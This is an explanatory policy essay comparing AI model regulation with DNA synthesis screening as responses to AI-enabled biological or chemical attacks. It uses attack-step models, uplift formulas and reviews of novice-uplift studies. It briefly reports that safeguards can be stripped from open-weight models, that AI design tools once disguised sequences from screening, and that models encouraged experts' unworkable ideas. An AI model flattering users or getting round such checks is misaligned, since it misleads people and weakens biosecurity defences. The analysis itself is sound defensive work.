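# Would governments regulate AI models after an AI-enabled attack when another control would work better?

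## The steps of an attack and where governments can intervene

Biosecurity and chemical security policies aim to keep people from making and using biological and chemical weapons. Governments investigate suspects, decide who may hold dangerous pathogens, restrict the sale of some chemicals, and stockpile vaccines and antidotes. Some also ask companies that make synthetic DNA to check who is ordering what. Regulating artificial intelligence is the newest of these tools. AI chatbots can explain science and help plan experiments, which could also help an attacker. In 2023, a White House executive order called for tests of whether AI could make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats easier to develop, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares.

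If a group one day used a chatbot on the way to a mass killing, AI would probably dominate the news. It might still be the wrong place to act. Checking DNA orders, say, might prevent more deaths than any rule about chatbots. That possibility raises two questions:

1. Would states regulate AI models even where another control works better?
2. Would doing so make the better control less likely?

Governments that regulate AI models after an attack might also adopt a control that would work better. A legislature could pass an AI law and later a DNA-screening law, and the AI law might even help the screening law pass (crowding in). Or the AI law could use up the money, attention and political support that the screening law needed (crowding out).

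AI rules may also help prevent attacks. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists model safeguards and oversight of DNA synthesis as two places where policy could do most. Model safeguards are the refusals, filters and access limits that an AI developer uses to stop a model from helping with weapons. Anyone who claims that another control works better therefore has to show it for a given threat, by estimating how much harm each control prevents and at what cost.

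An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) predicts that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack would raise the odds of heavy-handed rules on safety filters, data collection, exports and the distribution of models. The article's list does not include rules for DNA suppliers or chemical sellers.

### From intent to aftermath

In *Beyond Security Theater*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2009) describes a terrorist attack as a series of events: planning, recruiting, funding, practising, executing and aftermath. A biological or chemical attack has more steps between planning and execution, because the attackers must first obtain a weapon they cannot buy.

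The first step in an attack is intent. Very few people want to commit mass murder, which is one of Schneier's two reasons why terrorism is rare. The other is that attacks are hard to carry out. The attacker then plans, choosing a weapon and a target and looking for money and helpers.

Then the attackers need knowledge, which is the step where chatbots matter most. Some of that knowledge can be written down. The rest is tacit, the hands-on skill that people learn in a laboratory and can rarely put into words. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI so far helps mainly with digital tasks, and that tacit knowledge and physical work remain substantial barriers, though they also cite an analysis arguing that researchers overstate those barriers. Knowing how to do something is also not enough outside the laboratory. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*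 (2026) describes how a faction of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film. Eighteen fighters died in training, and eight made the jump.

The attacker next needs materials and equipment. A biological weapon requires a pathogen, or synthetic DNA from which to build one, and a chemical weapon requires precursors, the chemicals used to make it. A chatbot cannot supply any of these. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (War on the Rocks, 2026) points out that AI tools will not let anyone manufacture a virus without access to the biology supply chain.

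In the production step, attackers turn the materials into a working weapon. They have to make enough of it without poisoning themselves or being noticed. In the delivery step, they expose the victims to it. The last step is the defenders' response, in which doctors notice something unusual, laboratories identify it, and health agencies treat and isolate people. How well they do this can determine whether a release kills a few people or many. The article in War on the Rocks puts this step ahead of all the others and calls the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses the cornerstone of defence against AI-related biological risk.

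Every step up to and including delivery must work for an attack to succeed. A group with a 70 per cent chance of success at each of six independent steps would complete all six about 12 per cent of the time. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with millions of dollars and fewer than two dozen technical members, tried to use botulinum and anthrax in the 1990s. CSIS notes that the cult completed many of the steps but still failed. Terrorists since 2001 have produced only crude weapons of low lethality, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* (2026).

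The barriers were already falling before AI chatbots were widely available. In 2017, two Canadian scientists rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, for about $100,000, using DNA fragments they ordered from a commercial supplier and received by mail. The scientists were working on vaccines and cancer treatments, but the episode still alarmed people. AI plays no part in CSIS's account of it.

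### The controls at each step

A government can control something at every step of an attack. The visibility ratings below are rough and based on whether an ordinary person ever encounters the control.

| Step | Controls | Who operates them | Visibility to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Investigation, informants, mental-health care, warnings from families and schools | Police, intelligence services, clinicians | Low until an arrest |
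| Planning | Surveillance of suspects; monitoring of chatbot users and reports to police | Police, AI developers | Low until a failure becomes public |
| Knowledge | Model safeguards; limits on publishing hazardous research | AI developers, journals, research funders | High for chatbots, low for journals |
| Materials | Synthesis screening (checks on DNA and RNA orders and on the customers who place them); controls on benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA or RNA in the user's own laboratory); precursor rules; pathogen permits | DNA suppliers, equipment makers, chemical sellers, regulators | Low, except where shops refuse a sale |
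| Production | Laboratory licences and inspections, staff vetting, reports of theft | Laboratories, regulators | Low |
| Delivery | Guards, bag searches, air sensors | Police, transport agencies, venue owners | High, apart from sensors |
| Response | Disease surveillance, diagnostics, vaccines, antidotes, hospital capacity | Health agencies, hospitals | Low beforehand, high during an emergency |

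The controls that people see are mostly at two steps, knowledge and delivery. Quite a few people have had a chatbot refuse a request, and nearly all have opened a bag for a security guard, but hardly anyone has ordered a gene, so few have encountered the controls on gene orders.

The controls also differ in which attackers and weapons they cover. Synthesis screening applies when a digital sequence becomes a physical molecule, so it can catch an attacker who never used AI. It does nothing about a chemical weapon, or about a pathogen that someone stole or found in nature. Model safeguards apply across weapon types, but only to people who use a safeguarded model. In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Harvard Gazette, 2026), computer scientist Stephen Casper distinguishes closed-weight models, where the developer controls every point of access, from open-weight models,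 which anyone can download and alter. Casper thinks developers can make closed-weight models very secure by stacking several safeguards, but that open-weight ones are much harder to protect.

Schneier holds that defences work best at the beginning and end of an attack (intelligence, investigation, emergency response) and worst where they require the defender to guess the plot. Safeguards against weapons questions and checks on DNA orders both come in the middle and involve some guessing, so his argument counts against both. But Schneier was writing about bombs and guns, with hundreds of possible tactics and millions of targets. There are fewer routes to a mass-casualty pathogen, so a well-placed control in the middle is more plausible than it is for a shopping-mall bombing.

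Most specialists want several layers of controls at once. CSIS says no single intervention is enough. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) wants a layered system in place before anyone shows that AI-enabled bioweapons work. This is sound advice, but a government would still have to choose, because it cannot fund and enforce every layer equally in the months after an attack.

### Chokepoints, bottlenecks and theatre

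Writers on this subject use several of the key words loosely, and the looseness hides the disagreement.

The *salient technology* is the one that the public and officials most associate with an attack, regardless of how much it contributed. Knowing which technology is salient doesn't help identify which control would have saved lives.

A *chokepoint* is a step that most routes to an attack must pass through and that a government can control. A *bottleneck* is the step where a given amount of control reduces expected harm the most, after attackers have adapted. One way attackers adapt is by *substitution*, which means switching to another tool, supplier or method when a government controls the first one.

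A step can be a chokepoint without being the bottleneck, and vice versa. A government's controls on a true chokepoint might be so easy to evade that spending money on them achieves little. Attackers do not have to get past hospitals to carry out an attack, so the response step is not a chokepoint, but it could still be the bottleneck.

CSIS calls model safeguards a "choke point", but they are not obviously one on the strict definition, because Aum Shinrikyo got most of the way without AI and others could too. That will change if nearly every future attacker relies on AI. The DNA synthesis "bottleneck" that Chan and colleagues describe is a chokepoint, because digital designs must pass through it to become physical. Whether screening there would reduce harm more than other controls depends on how easily attackers could go elsewhere.

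A *symbolic rule* is one that a government adopts mainly to show that it is acting, with little expected effect on the risk. Politicians often pass effective laws for show, but those laws are not symbolic in this sense.

The phrase *security theatre* comes from Schneier's book *Beyond Fear* (2003), where it describes countermeasures that "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality". Barry Popik's *Security Theater* reproduces the original passage, which starts from the premise that a good countermeasure should provide both. The standard example is the National Guard troops who stood in American airports with unloaded guns after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

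*In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) defends some security theatre as a cheap way to calm people who feel less safe than they are. One example is tamper-resistant packaging for medicines, introduced after some widely reported poisonings in the 1980s. A determined poisoner could defeat it, but it brought public fear closer to the actual risk, which was minimal. Schneier thought even the unarmed troops were probably the right decision. He objects to theatre that is expensive or replaces real protection. An AI rule that did little but reassure people would therefore be a bad choice mainly if it was expensive or crowded out a better control.

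### One attack, several causes

Suppose a small group wants to kill as many people as it can. Its members plan for months with the help of a chatbot. They buy synthetic DNA from a supplier that does not screen its orders or customers. They produce and release a pathogen, and hundreds of people die. Call this the *unscreened-order case*.

What caused the deaths? The usual test asks whether the harm would have happened without a given factor, and here many factors pass:

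- Without the group's intent there is no attack.
- Without the chatbot the members might have given up, or botched the work.
- Without the supplier they might never have had the material.
- If the owner of their workspace had asked questions, production might have stopped.
- If doctors had recognised the disease a week earlier, fewer people would have died.

Each of these sentences is true, and each suggests a different law. An investigator who starts by looking at AI will find how AI contributed. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), which Casper co-wrote, studies how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack. That is a reasonable subject, but DNA-synthesis specialists studying the same attack would identify different mistakes.

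The test also covers only the past attack, while a regulator needs to know what would stop the next group. For the chatbot, that depends on whether the members could have got the same help from another model, a textbook or a trained friend. The difference AI makes over such alternatives is called *uplift*. For the supplier, it depends on whether another company would have filled the order. Closing one supplier would achieve little if a dozen others also skip the checks, just as fixing one chatbot would achieve little while a dozen unguarded models remain online. The unscreened-order case therefore does not by itself show that screening is the bottleneck.

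The public would probably focus on the AI model before the analysis was finished. Newspapers can print a chat log, which is in plain language, and it would probably draw more attention than a supplier's invoice.

### The record so far

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a mass-casualty biological or chemical attack enabled by AI. Casper told the Harvard Gazette in October that there had been no major biological or chemical incidents "so far", but argued that the risk was credible within months or a year or two. There is also no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project or released a pathogen on its own, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* (2026).

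In their pre-mortem, Casper et al. count an event as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Some frontier AI laws use the same figures. This threshold doesn't specify how much of the harm must be due to AI, which people would dispute after a real attack.

Smaller and failed cases are common. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Casper mentions a case in India in which people consulted models about harmful substances such as ricin. Ricin comes from a plant, so screening DNA orders would not have helped. Former Boko Haram members describe heavy use of chatbots, but the researcher Antonia Juelich, quoted in The Decoder, says that use "remains conventional".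 Chatbots may have added to the death toll of some bombing or raid.

The best-documented killing had several causes. On 10 February 2026 a shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them at a school. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) draws on the shooter's chat history, which includes advice from ChatGPT on firearm parts. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had closed one of the shooter's accounts eight months before the shooting over conversations about gun violence, and the shooter then opened a second one. Some employees urged the company to tell the authorities, but it did not.

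The attack falls far below the threshold of 50, and it involved guns rather than pathogens. The article's headline names ChatGPT, but the article also reports a history of psychiatric hospitalisation, a modified semiautomatic rifle, a 3D printer, and an alleged accomplice in Washington State who, prosecutors say, gave advice and money over Discord. The accused has pleaded not guilty. A government could respond with a law on gun parts, psychiatric care, private messaging or what AI companies must report to the police.

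## How to compare the value of different controls

A government choosing among several laws after an attack needs a way to rank them. The usual method starts from expected harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines risk as the product of three numbers: how often people start an attack, the chance that every step succeeds, and the harm from a successful attack. It then compares the risk when attackers use AI with a baseline in which they use little or none.

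Arrests and deterrence reduce the number of attempted attacks. Model safeguards and synthesis screening mostly reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds, and vaccines and hospitals reduce the harm from a successful attack. Halving any one of these three halves the expected harm, so a government can compare a hospital programme with a DNA synthesis screening rule by how much each reduces expected harm.

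### Why the hardest step is not automatically the best one to control

It is tempting to put controls at the step where attackers already struggle most. The arithmetic doesn't support that as a general rule.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the chances of passing each stage of a biological attack, because every stage must succeed. Suppose 80 per cent of groups produce a workable plan, and 5 per cent of those go on to make and release a weapon. Overall, 4 per cent of groups succeed. A control that halves either rate, from 80 to 40 per cent or from 5 to 2.5 per cent, reduces overall success to 2 per cent.

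Most controls reduce an attacker's chance of completing a step by a proportion. A supplier that catches half of all malicious orders does so whether the rest of the attack is easy or hard. Controls on hard steps would prevent more attacks if every control removed the same number of percentage points. Taking two points off the 5 per cent step would prevent 40 per cent of attacks, while taking two points off the 80 per cent step would prevent 2.5 per cent. Some steps are also hard for reasons that a government can do little to strengthen, such as the hands-on skill that production takes. The value of a control depends on how far it can reduce the chance of completing a step, what it costs, and how easily attackers can get around it.

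The product model is exact only if each number is the chance of passing a step *for attackers who passed all the earlier ones*, and a control can change who those attackers are. If 50 skilled groups each have a 20 per cent chance of success and 50 unskilled groups each have a 1 per cent chance, an average of 10.5 attacks succeed. A control that stops every unskilled group removes half the groups but prevents an average of only 0.5 attacks, a cut of about 5 per cent. Anterola and colleagues deal with this by estimating the chances separately for each level of attacker skill.

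An attacker can also complete some steps by more than one route. Anterola and colleagues treat acquisition and delivery this way, because an attacker who fails by one route may succeed by another. If one route works 30 per cent of the time and a second, independent route works 20 per cent of the time, an attacker who can try both succeeds 44 per cent of the time. A control that completely closes the better route still leaves a 20 per cent chance of success, so it cuts the attacker's chance of completing the step by a little over half.

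In the same model, if AI makes a sound plan five times as likely, it also makes a successful attack five times as likely. The absolute increase may still be small, such as from one in 10,000 to one in 2,000. In that absolute sense, Anterola and colleagues are right that even very large help with information may not raise the chance of success much while the physical steps stay hard. A step that attackers already pass 80 per cent of the time can improve by a factor of 1.25 at most, so AI gives large uplift only by helping with steps where attackers would otherwise usually fail. Biological design tools and automated laboratories could provide that help, so Anterola and colleagues regard the protection from physical barriers as temporary.

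### A formula for each control

Start with a rule that requires AI developers to keep their models from helping with weapons. Let *s* be an attacker's chance of success without AI. With AI the chance is *u* × *s*, where *u* is the uplift factor, so *u* = 2 means that AI doubles the chance. Assume that every attacker tries to use AI, and that the rule actually denies help to a share *e* of them. Those attackers fall back to *s*. The others stay at *u* × *s*. The average chance of success is now

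*e* × *s* + (1 − *e*) × *u* × *s*

Before the rule it was *u* × *s*. Subtracting the new average from the old one, and dividing by the old one, gives the proportional cut in successful attacks:

**AI rule: *e*(1 − 1/*u*)**

If *u* is 2, even a perfect rule prevents only half of the successful attacks, because the other half would have succeeded without AI. As *u* becomes very large, the cut in successful attacks approaches *e*, and further increases in *u* hardly change it.

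A chatbot's refusal rate for dangerous requests does not measure *e*, because an attacker refused by one model can still get help from another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that many safeguards on models lack thorough testing and that users can remove them from open-weight models. Both are reasons to doubt a high value of *e*.

For synthesis screening, let *n* be the share of would-be successful attacks whose route needs ordered DNA. Let *q* be the chance that the order reaches a supplier that screens, and *d* the chance that the supplier then stops it. Screening prevents an attack only if all three things happen, so the cut is

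**Screening: *n* · *q* · *d***

This formula has no *u* because a supplier can stop an order whether or not the customer ever used a chatbot. Suppose one attack per century would succeed without AI, and AI raises this to ten. A screening system that stops half of them would prevent half an attack per century without AI and five with it. So if AI makes attacks much more likely, that is a reason to do more to prevent them, and it raises the value of screening as well as the value of AI rules.

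### A worked example

The values below are illustrative. I.e. they show how the comparison works and are not estimates of anything.

| Control | Assumed values | Cut in successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI rule, modest uplift | *e* = 0.4, *u* = 2 | 20% |
| AI rule, large uplift | *e* = 0.4, *u* = 10 | 36% |
| Screening, attackers do not look for lax suppliers | *n* = 0.7, *q* = 0.8, *d* = 0.9 | about 50% |
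| Screening, attackers seek out lax suppliers | *n* = 0.7, *q* = 0.4, *d* = 0.9 | about 25% |

If attackers don't look for lax suppliers, screening works better than the AI rule however much uplift the models provide. Screening achieves a 50 per cent cut, while the AI rule's cut can't exceed *e*, which is 40 per cent. Better safeguards could change this by raising *e*.

If attackers do seek out lax suppliers, which control prevents more attacks depends on uplift (*u*), the factor by which AI multiplies an attacker's chances. The two controls are equal when 0.4(1 − 1/*u*) = 0.252, or *u* is about 2.7. The AI rule prevents more attacks than screening only if uplift is higher than that. Two people could therefore agree on everything about DNA suppliers and still disagree about which law to pass, because one thinks AI doubles an attacker's chances and the other thinks it quadruples them.

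A government could also adopt both controls. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, combine independent layers of security by multiplying the chances that each one fails. If an AI rule alone would cut attacks by 20 per cent and screening alone would cut them by 50 per cent, about 40 per cent of attacks would get past both (0.8 × 0.5), a cut of about 60 per cent. Adding the AI rule to screening would therefore reduce attacks by only 10 more percentage points, compared with 20 if the rule were the only control.

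Independence is a strong assumption, as Stewart and Mueller acknowledge. The combined reduction is only 50 per cent if screening would have stopped everyone the AI rule stops, and 70 per cent if the two controls stop entirely different people. Some overlap seems likely, since both controls would mostly stop beginners, who are the least able to find an unguarded model or a lax supplier.

Nobody can check these inputs against a record of past attacks. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues could draw on surveys of losses and on tests in which AI models attack a simulated network. For biological weapons, they found no comparable data, since the modern rate of successful sophisticated attacks is effectively zero, and they declined to calculate a figure. The estimates therefore have to come from structured expert judgement, which can show which input a decision depends on but is too imprecise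 to settle a choice between a 25 per cent cut and a 30 per cent one.

### What changes when attackers adapt

The screening formula assumes a single order, but real attackers can try again. With *q* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.9, screening stops a single order 72 per cent of the time, but stops all three of three independent orders only 37 per cent of the time. After multiplying by *n*, the cut falls from 50 per cent to 26 per cent. A supplier that reports a suspicious order to the police can prevent the second attempt, so reporting the order may be worth as much as refusing it.

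Because attackers can try again, partial screening can also be nearly useless. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), written by staff of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, models an attacker's path through deterrence, choice of supplier, screening, possible arrest and another try. In that model, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10 to 20 per cent achieves almost nothing, and gains come quickly only past 50 or 60 per cent. A basic calculation gives a similar curve. If an attacker picks suppliers at random and gets three tries, and *d* is 0.9, screening stops all three less than 1 per cent of the time when a fifth of suppliers screen, 9 per cent when half do, and 37 per cent when four-fifths do.

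*q* can therefore differ from the share of suppliers that screen. An attacker with a list of the suppliers that don't screen could push *q* close to zero even if most of the industry screens. So IFP wants governments to prevent attackers from knowing which suppliers screen, and rejects the view that one lax supplier makes all the others' screening useless. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, and car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2 per cent of cars did.

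This kind of deterrence can matter a great deal. If screening deters a fifth of attackers before they order anything, the 25 per cent cut in the lax-supplier case becomes 40 per cent. But the analogy with car thieves is imperfect, because a thief wants to sell the car and stay out of prison, while someone planning a mass killing may accept arrest or death and would be deterred mainly by the prospect of failing.

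Some critics argue against using probabilities to analyze intelligent attackers, because they will switch to whatever is unguarded. Stewart and Mueller reply that many terrorists are neither very intelligent nor very adaptive. They cite interviews and court records from Spain and the United Kingdom as evidence that militants make basic mistakes and learn slowly. In the worked example, this disagreement about how well attackers adapt is about whether *q* is nearer 0.8 or 0.4. Stewart and Mueller's argument applies less well to biological weapons than to hijackings, because a group that can produce a pathogen is probably more capable than the average terrorist cell.

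Attackers may also switch routes. IFP considers live pathogens about as important a chokepoint as synthetic DNA, since someone who already has a pathogen doesn't need to build one. If screening pushed attackers towards that route and *n* fell from 0.7 to 0.5, the cut would drop from 50 per cent to 36, the same as the AI rule achieves with a tenfold uplift. The case for a control weakens less if attackers switch to a less deadly weapon. If half of the attackers stopped by screening turn to a weapon with a fifth of the expected harm, screening keeps nine-tenths of its benefit.

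Finally, AI can lower *d*. IFP describes a study in which protein-design tools from around 2023 could disguise dangerous sequences from screening software. Developers have since patched the software, and tests with harmless proteins suggested that the disguised versions did not work reliably. If better tools still lowered *d* from 0.9 to 0.5, screening would cut attacks by 28 per cent instead of 50. A rule on design tools that prevented this decline would preserve the other 22 percentage points. "AI regulation" also includes rules that only make chatbots refuse weapons questions, which would not prevent the decline and so have a very different value.

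### Cost

A control that prevents fewer attacks can still be the better buy. Stewart and Mueller calculate the net benefit of a security measure as

(chance of a successful attack without the measure) × (loss from the attack) × (proportional cut in risk) − (cost of the measure)

Nobody knows the chance of an attack, but we can calculate how likely one must be for a control to pay for itself. This break-even method has been applied to hijackings, but it works for any control. Suppose an attack would cost society $100 billion, and a screening law costs $100 million a year and cuts the risk by 25 per cent. The law breaks even if the yearly chance of an attack is 0.4 per cent, or one attack in 250 years. An AI rule that costs $1 billion a year and cuts the risk by 36 per cent breaks even at about 2.8 per cent, or one attack in 36 years. These costs are invented, and with other figures the AI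 rule could have the lower break-even point.

A comparison of controls should count the benefits lost under each one, such as research that a scientist abandons because a model refuses to help. It should also count the harms each control would prevent beyond the attack in question. An AI rule might also hinder chemical weapons or cyberattacks, so counting only its effect on biological attacks would make it look worse than it is. IFP cites British analyses that estimate a gain of £3.50 for every £1 spent on mandatory screening in the United Kingdom. Any such estimate depends on the assumed probability of an attack.

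### Acting early or late in the chain

Many policy analysts apply a general view about where to intervene before they estimate the value of any particular control. Upstream controls act early, on general-purpose inputs such as computer chips, while downstream controls act close to the harm, on a particular use or purchase.

The main argument against upstream controls is that they restrict beneficial uses along with harmful ones. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, divide the AI industry into seven stages, from chip makers to end users, and argue that companies at the early stages know least about how the technology is used. Limits on advanced chips slow medical research and climate modelling as much as weapons work. They also encourage developers to work around them, for example by building models that need less computing power. A seller of chemicals or laboratory equipment,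 by contrast, knows who is buying what. Curl and Rozenshtein call such sellers and online marketplaces the last major chokepoint before harm occurs, though they add that buyers can move to less regulated ones.

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) weighs a restriction's benefits against its harms by multiplying two ratios: the total harm of misuse relative to the total value of legitimate use, and the share of misuse that the restriction prevents relative to the share of legitimate use that it blocks. The restriction does more good than harm if the product exceeds 1. Suppose one in a million requests to a chatbot is malicious, and a filter blocks half of the malicious requests and 1 per cent of the legitimate ones. The filter then blocks about 20,000 legitimate requests for each malicious one. That could be worthwhile if the malicious request would have led to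 a mass killing, but not if nearly all such requests would have led to no harm. Screening by a supplier interferes less with legitimate use, because the supplier can usually ask a legitimate customer for more information and then ship the order.

There are also good arguments for upstream controls. Curl and Rozenshtein accept that prevention is worth more when the harm is irreversible, and that courts can't easily reach foreign or anonymous attackers. Upstream industries often consist of a few large companies, which a regulator can watch more easily than thousands of small sellers. Downstream controls need someone to monitor individual uses, and whoever does so may lack the money or the motive.

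Whether a control is upstream or downstream also depends on what it is compared with. Chatbot safeguards are downstream of chips but upstream of DNA orders, which are themselves upstream of nearly every way to engineer a pandemic pathogen, according to IFP. Sentinel Bio and its research partners assessed more than 200 other places to intervene and judged none as promising as screening DNA orders, partly because a DNA order reveals both the customer and the intended product, while an order for ordinary laboratory supplies reveals much less. If IFP is right, screening has the breadth of an upstream control and much of the precision of a downstream one.

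Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions on AI capabilities are justified when later measures are not enough, the potential harm is large, and a targeted restriction is available. A mass-casualty weapon clearly meets the condition about harm. Whether the other two conditions hold depends on the particular rule and on how well the later measures work. They discuss a drug-discovery model that two researchers repurposed to predict toxins. They favour restricting access to such models, but they expect controls outside AI, such as screening orders for chemical synthesis, to matter even more.

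## How much AI models add to an attacker's chances

In the worked example, an AI rule prevents more attacks than DNA screening only if attackers seek out lax suppliers and AI multiplies their chances of success by more than about 2.7. Researchers can partly measure that factor, *u*, by giving some people an AI model and others only the internet, then comparing how well the two groups do tasks an attacker would also have to do. The other number in the formula, *e*, is the share of attackers the rule stops from getting help, and it is harder to measure.

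### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on hands-on work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study by the non-profit Active Site. Researchers randomly split 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. Everyone got 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory during the summer of 2025. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants any techniques beyond safety or told them which materials to choose.

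The five tasks were measuring liquids accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus that carried a fluorescent marker, and measuring RNA. The middle three were the core of the trial because together they represent the laboratory work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 who had the internet but no AI (6.6 per cent). Nine completions are too few to show much about whether AI helped. The team had planned for about 40 per cent of the AI group and 19 per cent of the internet group to finish. With so few people finishing, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

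The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. In the cell task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The models did worst at assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People who used the models more did no better at the cell task, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

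Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they added after the fact. They estimate an uplift of about 1.4 for a typical laboratory task (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62) and about 1.3 for the three core tasks together (0.69 to 2.35). If *u* is 1.3 and *e* is still 0.4, the AI rule prevents about 9 per cent of successful attacks. If *u* is 2.35, the top of the interval for the core tasks, the rule prevents 23 per cent, slightly less than the 25 per cent that screening prevents when attackers look for lax suppliers.

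That would favour screening if the trial had covered a whole attack, but it covered only the laboratory work. The team supplied the equipment and materials, separated the tasks and simplified some of them. Participants didn't have to plan an attack, buy anything suspicious or release anything. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, most evaluations also focus on the laboratory, and Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, says the operational side is less well understood. Uplift at separate steps multiplies, so a factor of 1.3 in the laboratory, 1.5 in planning and buying, and 1.5 in delivery would make about 2.9, above the break-even point. The two factors of 1.5 are invented, but they show how modest help at several steps could change which control works better.

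The trial's models are also more than a year old. Joe Torres, one of its senior authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that newer models seem less likely to produce plausible but wrong sequences, one of the main failures in the trial. Active Site scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026. The 2025 result is therefore a reasonable estimate of *u* for novices doing laboratory work with models from that summer, but it is probably too low for current models. The 2025 trial did not measure *e*, because the safety classifiers were off.

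### Written tests

AI models look much stronger on written tests. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments, which target practical know-how that textbooks tend to leave out. SecureBio gave portions of the test to about three dozen leading experts. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave questions from the test to novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study led by the company Scale AI with SecureBio. The scores for models alone are Hindustan Times's figures for the latest models in the first half of 2026.

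| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5% |
| Experts without AI | 22% |
| Novices with AI | 28% |
| Models alone | 55–61% |

The virology test was one of eight sets of tasks in the Scale AI study. Ten participants had no scientific training and alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each worked either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Across all the tasks, AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to about 17 per cent, roughly quadrupling the odds of a correct answer. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

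AI made no clear difference on one long virology problem, for which Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper. People without AI scored 58 per cent, and those with it scored 53 per cent. Refusals by the models and a missing part of the instructions make this result less reliable, but it suggests that much of AI's benefit on other tasks came from help finding the right source, which an attacker could also get from a knowledgeable friend.

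A score on a written test does not measure *u* directly. Making correct answers 3.4 times as common would make successful attacks 3.4 times as common only if a lack of answers had been stopping the attackers, and if those who get answers from AI do as well at every later step as those who would have had them anyway. The laboratory trial used models of about the same generation and found much less benefit. The two studies suggest that mid-2025 models helped novices a lot with knowledge but only a little with physical work.

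Yet that help could grow even if the models stayed the same. Novices with AI scored about half as well as the newest models did alone. Some of that gap is because the novices had older models, but in the Scale AI study too, models working alone often beat the people they were assisting. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. An attacker who learned to defer more, or who let an AI agent do the digital work, would get more help from the same model.

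Hindustan Times describes two findings from December 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. Two scientists at RAND, an American think tank, showed that commercial models could help with the trickiest stage of assembling the genetic material of poliovirus. These findings are strong evidence that models have the relevant knowledge. But they don't give a number for *u*, because an attacker might find a similar protocol without AI, and might still fail in the laboratory with one.

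### What developers conclude about current models

Most of the public evidence on the newest models comes from the companies that make them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of *new* weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the tests the company ran before releasing the model in September, places the model past CB-1 but short of CB-2.

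Passing CB-1 is closer to a precaution than to a finding of large uplift for novices. When Anthropic assessed the earlier Mythos 5, it found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model for such weapons, according to the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!*. The company was less tentative about well-resourced groups, which it thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift".

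In Anthropic's tests, people with doctorates worked much faster and wrote better plans for complex virology experiments when they used its models, but every plan still contained errors that would have made the experiment fail. The models also tended to encourage experts who proposed unworkable ideas. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed veterans of Cold War weapons programmes, points out in Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad.

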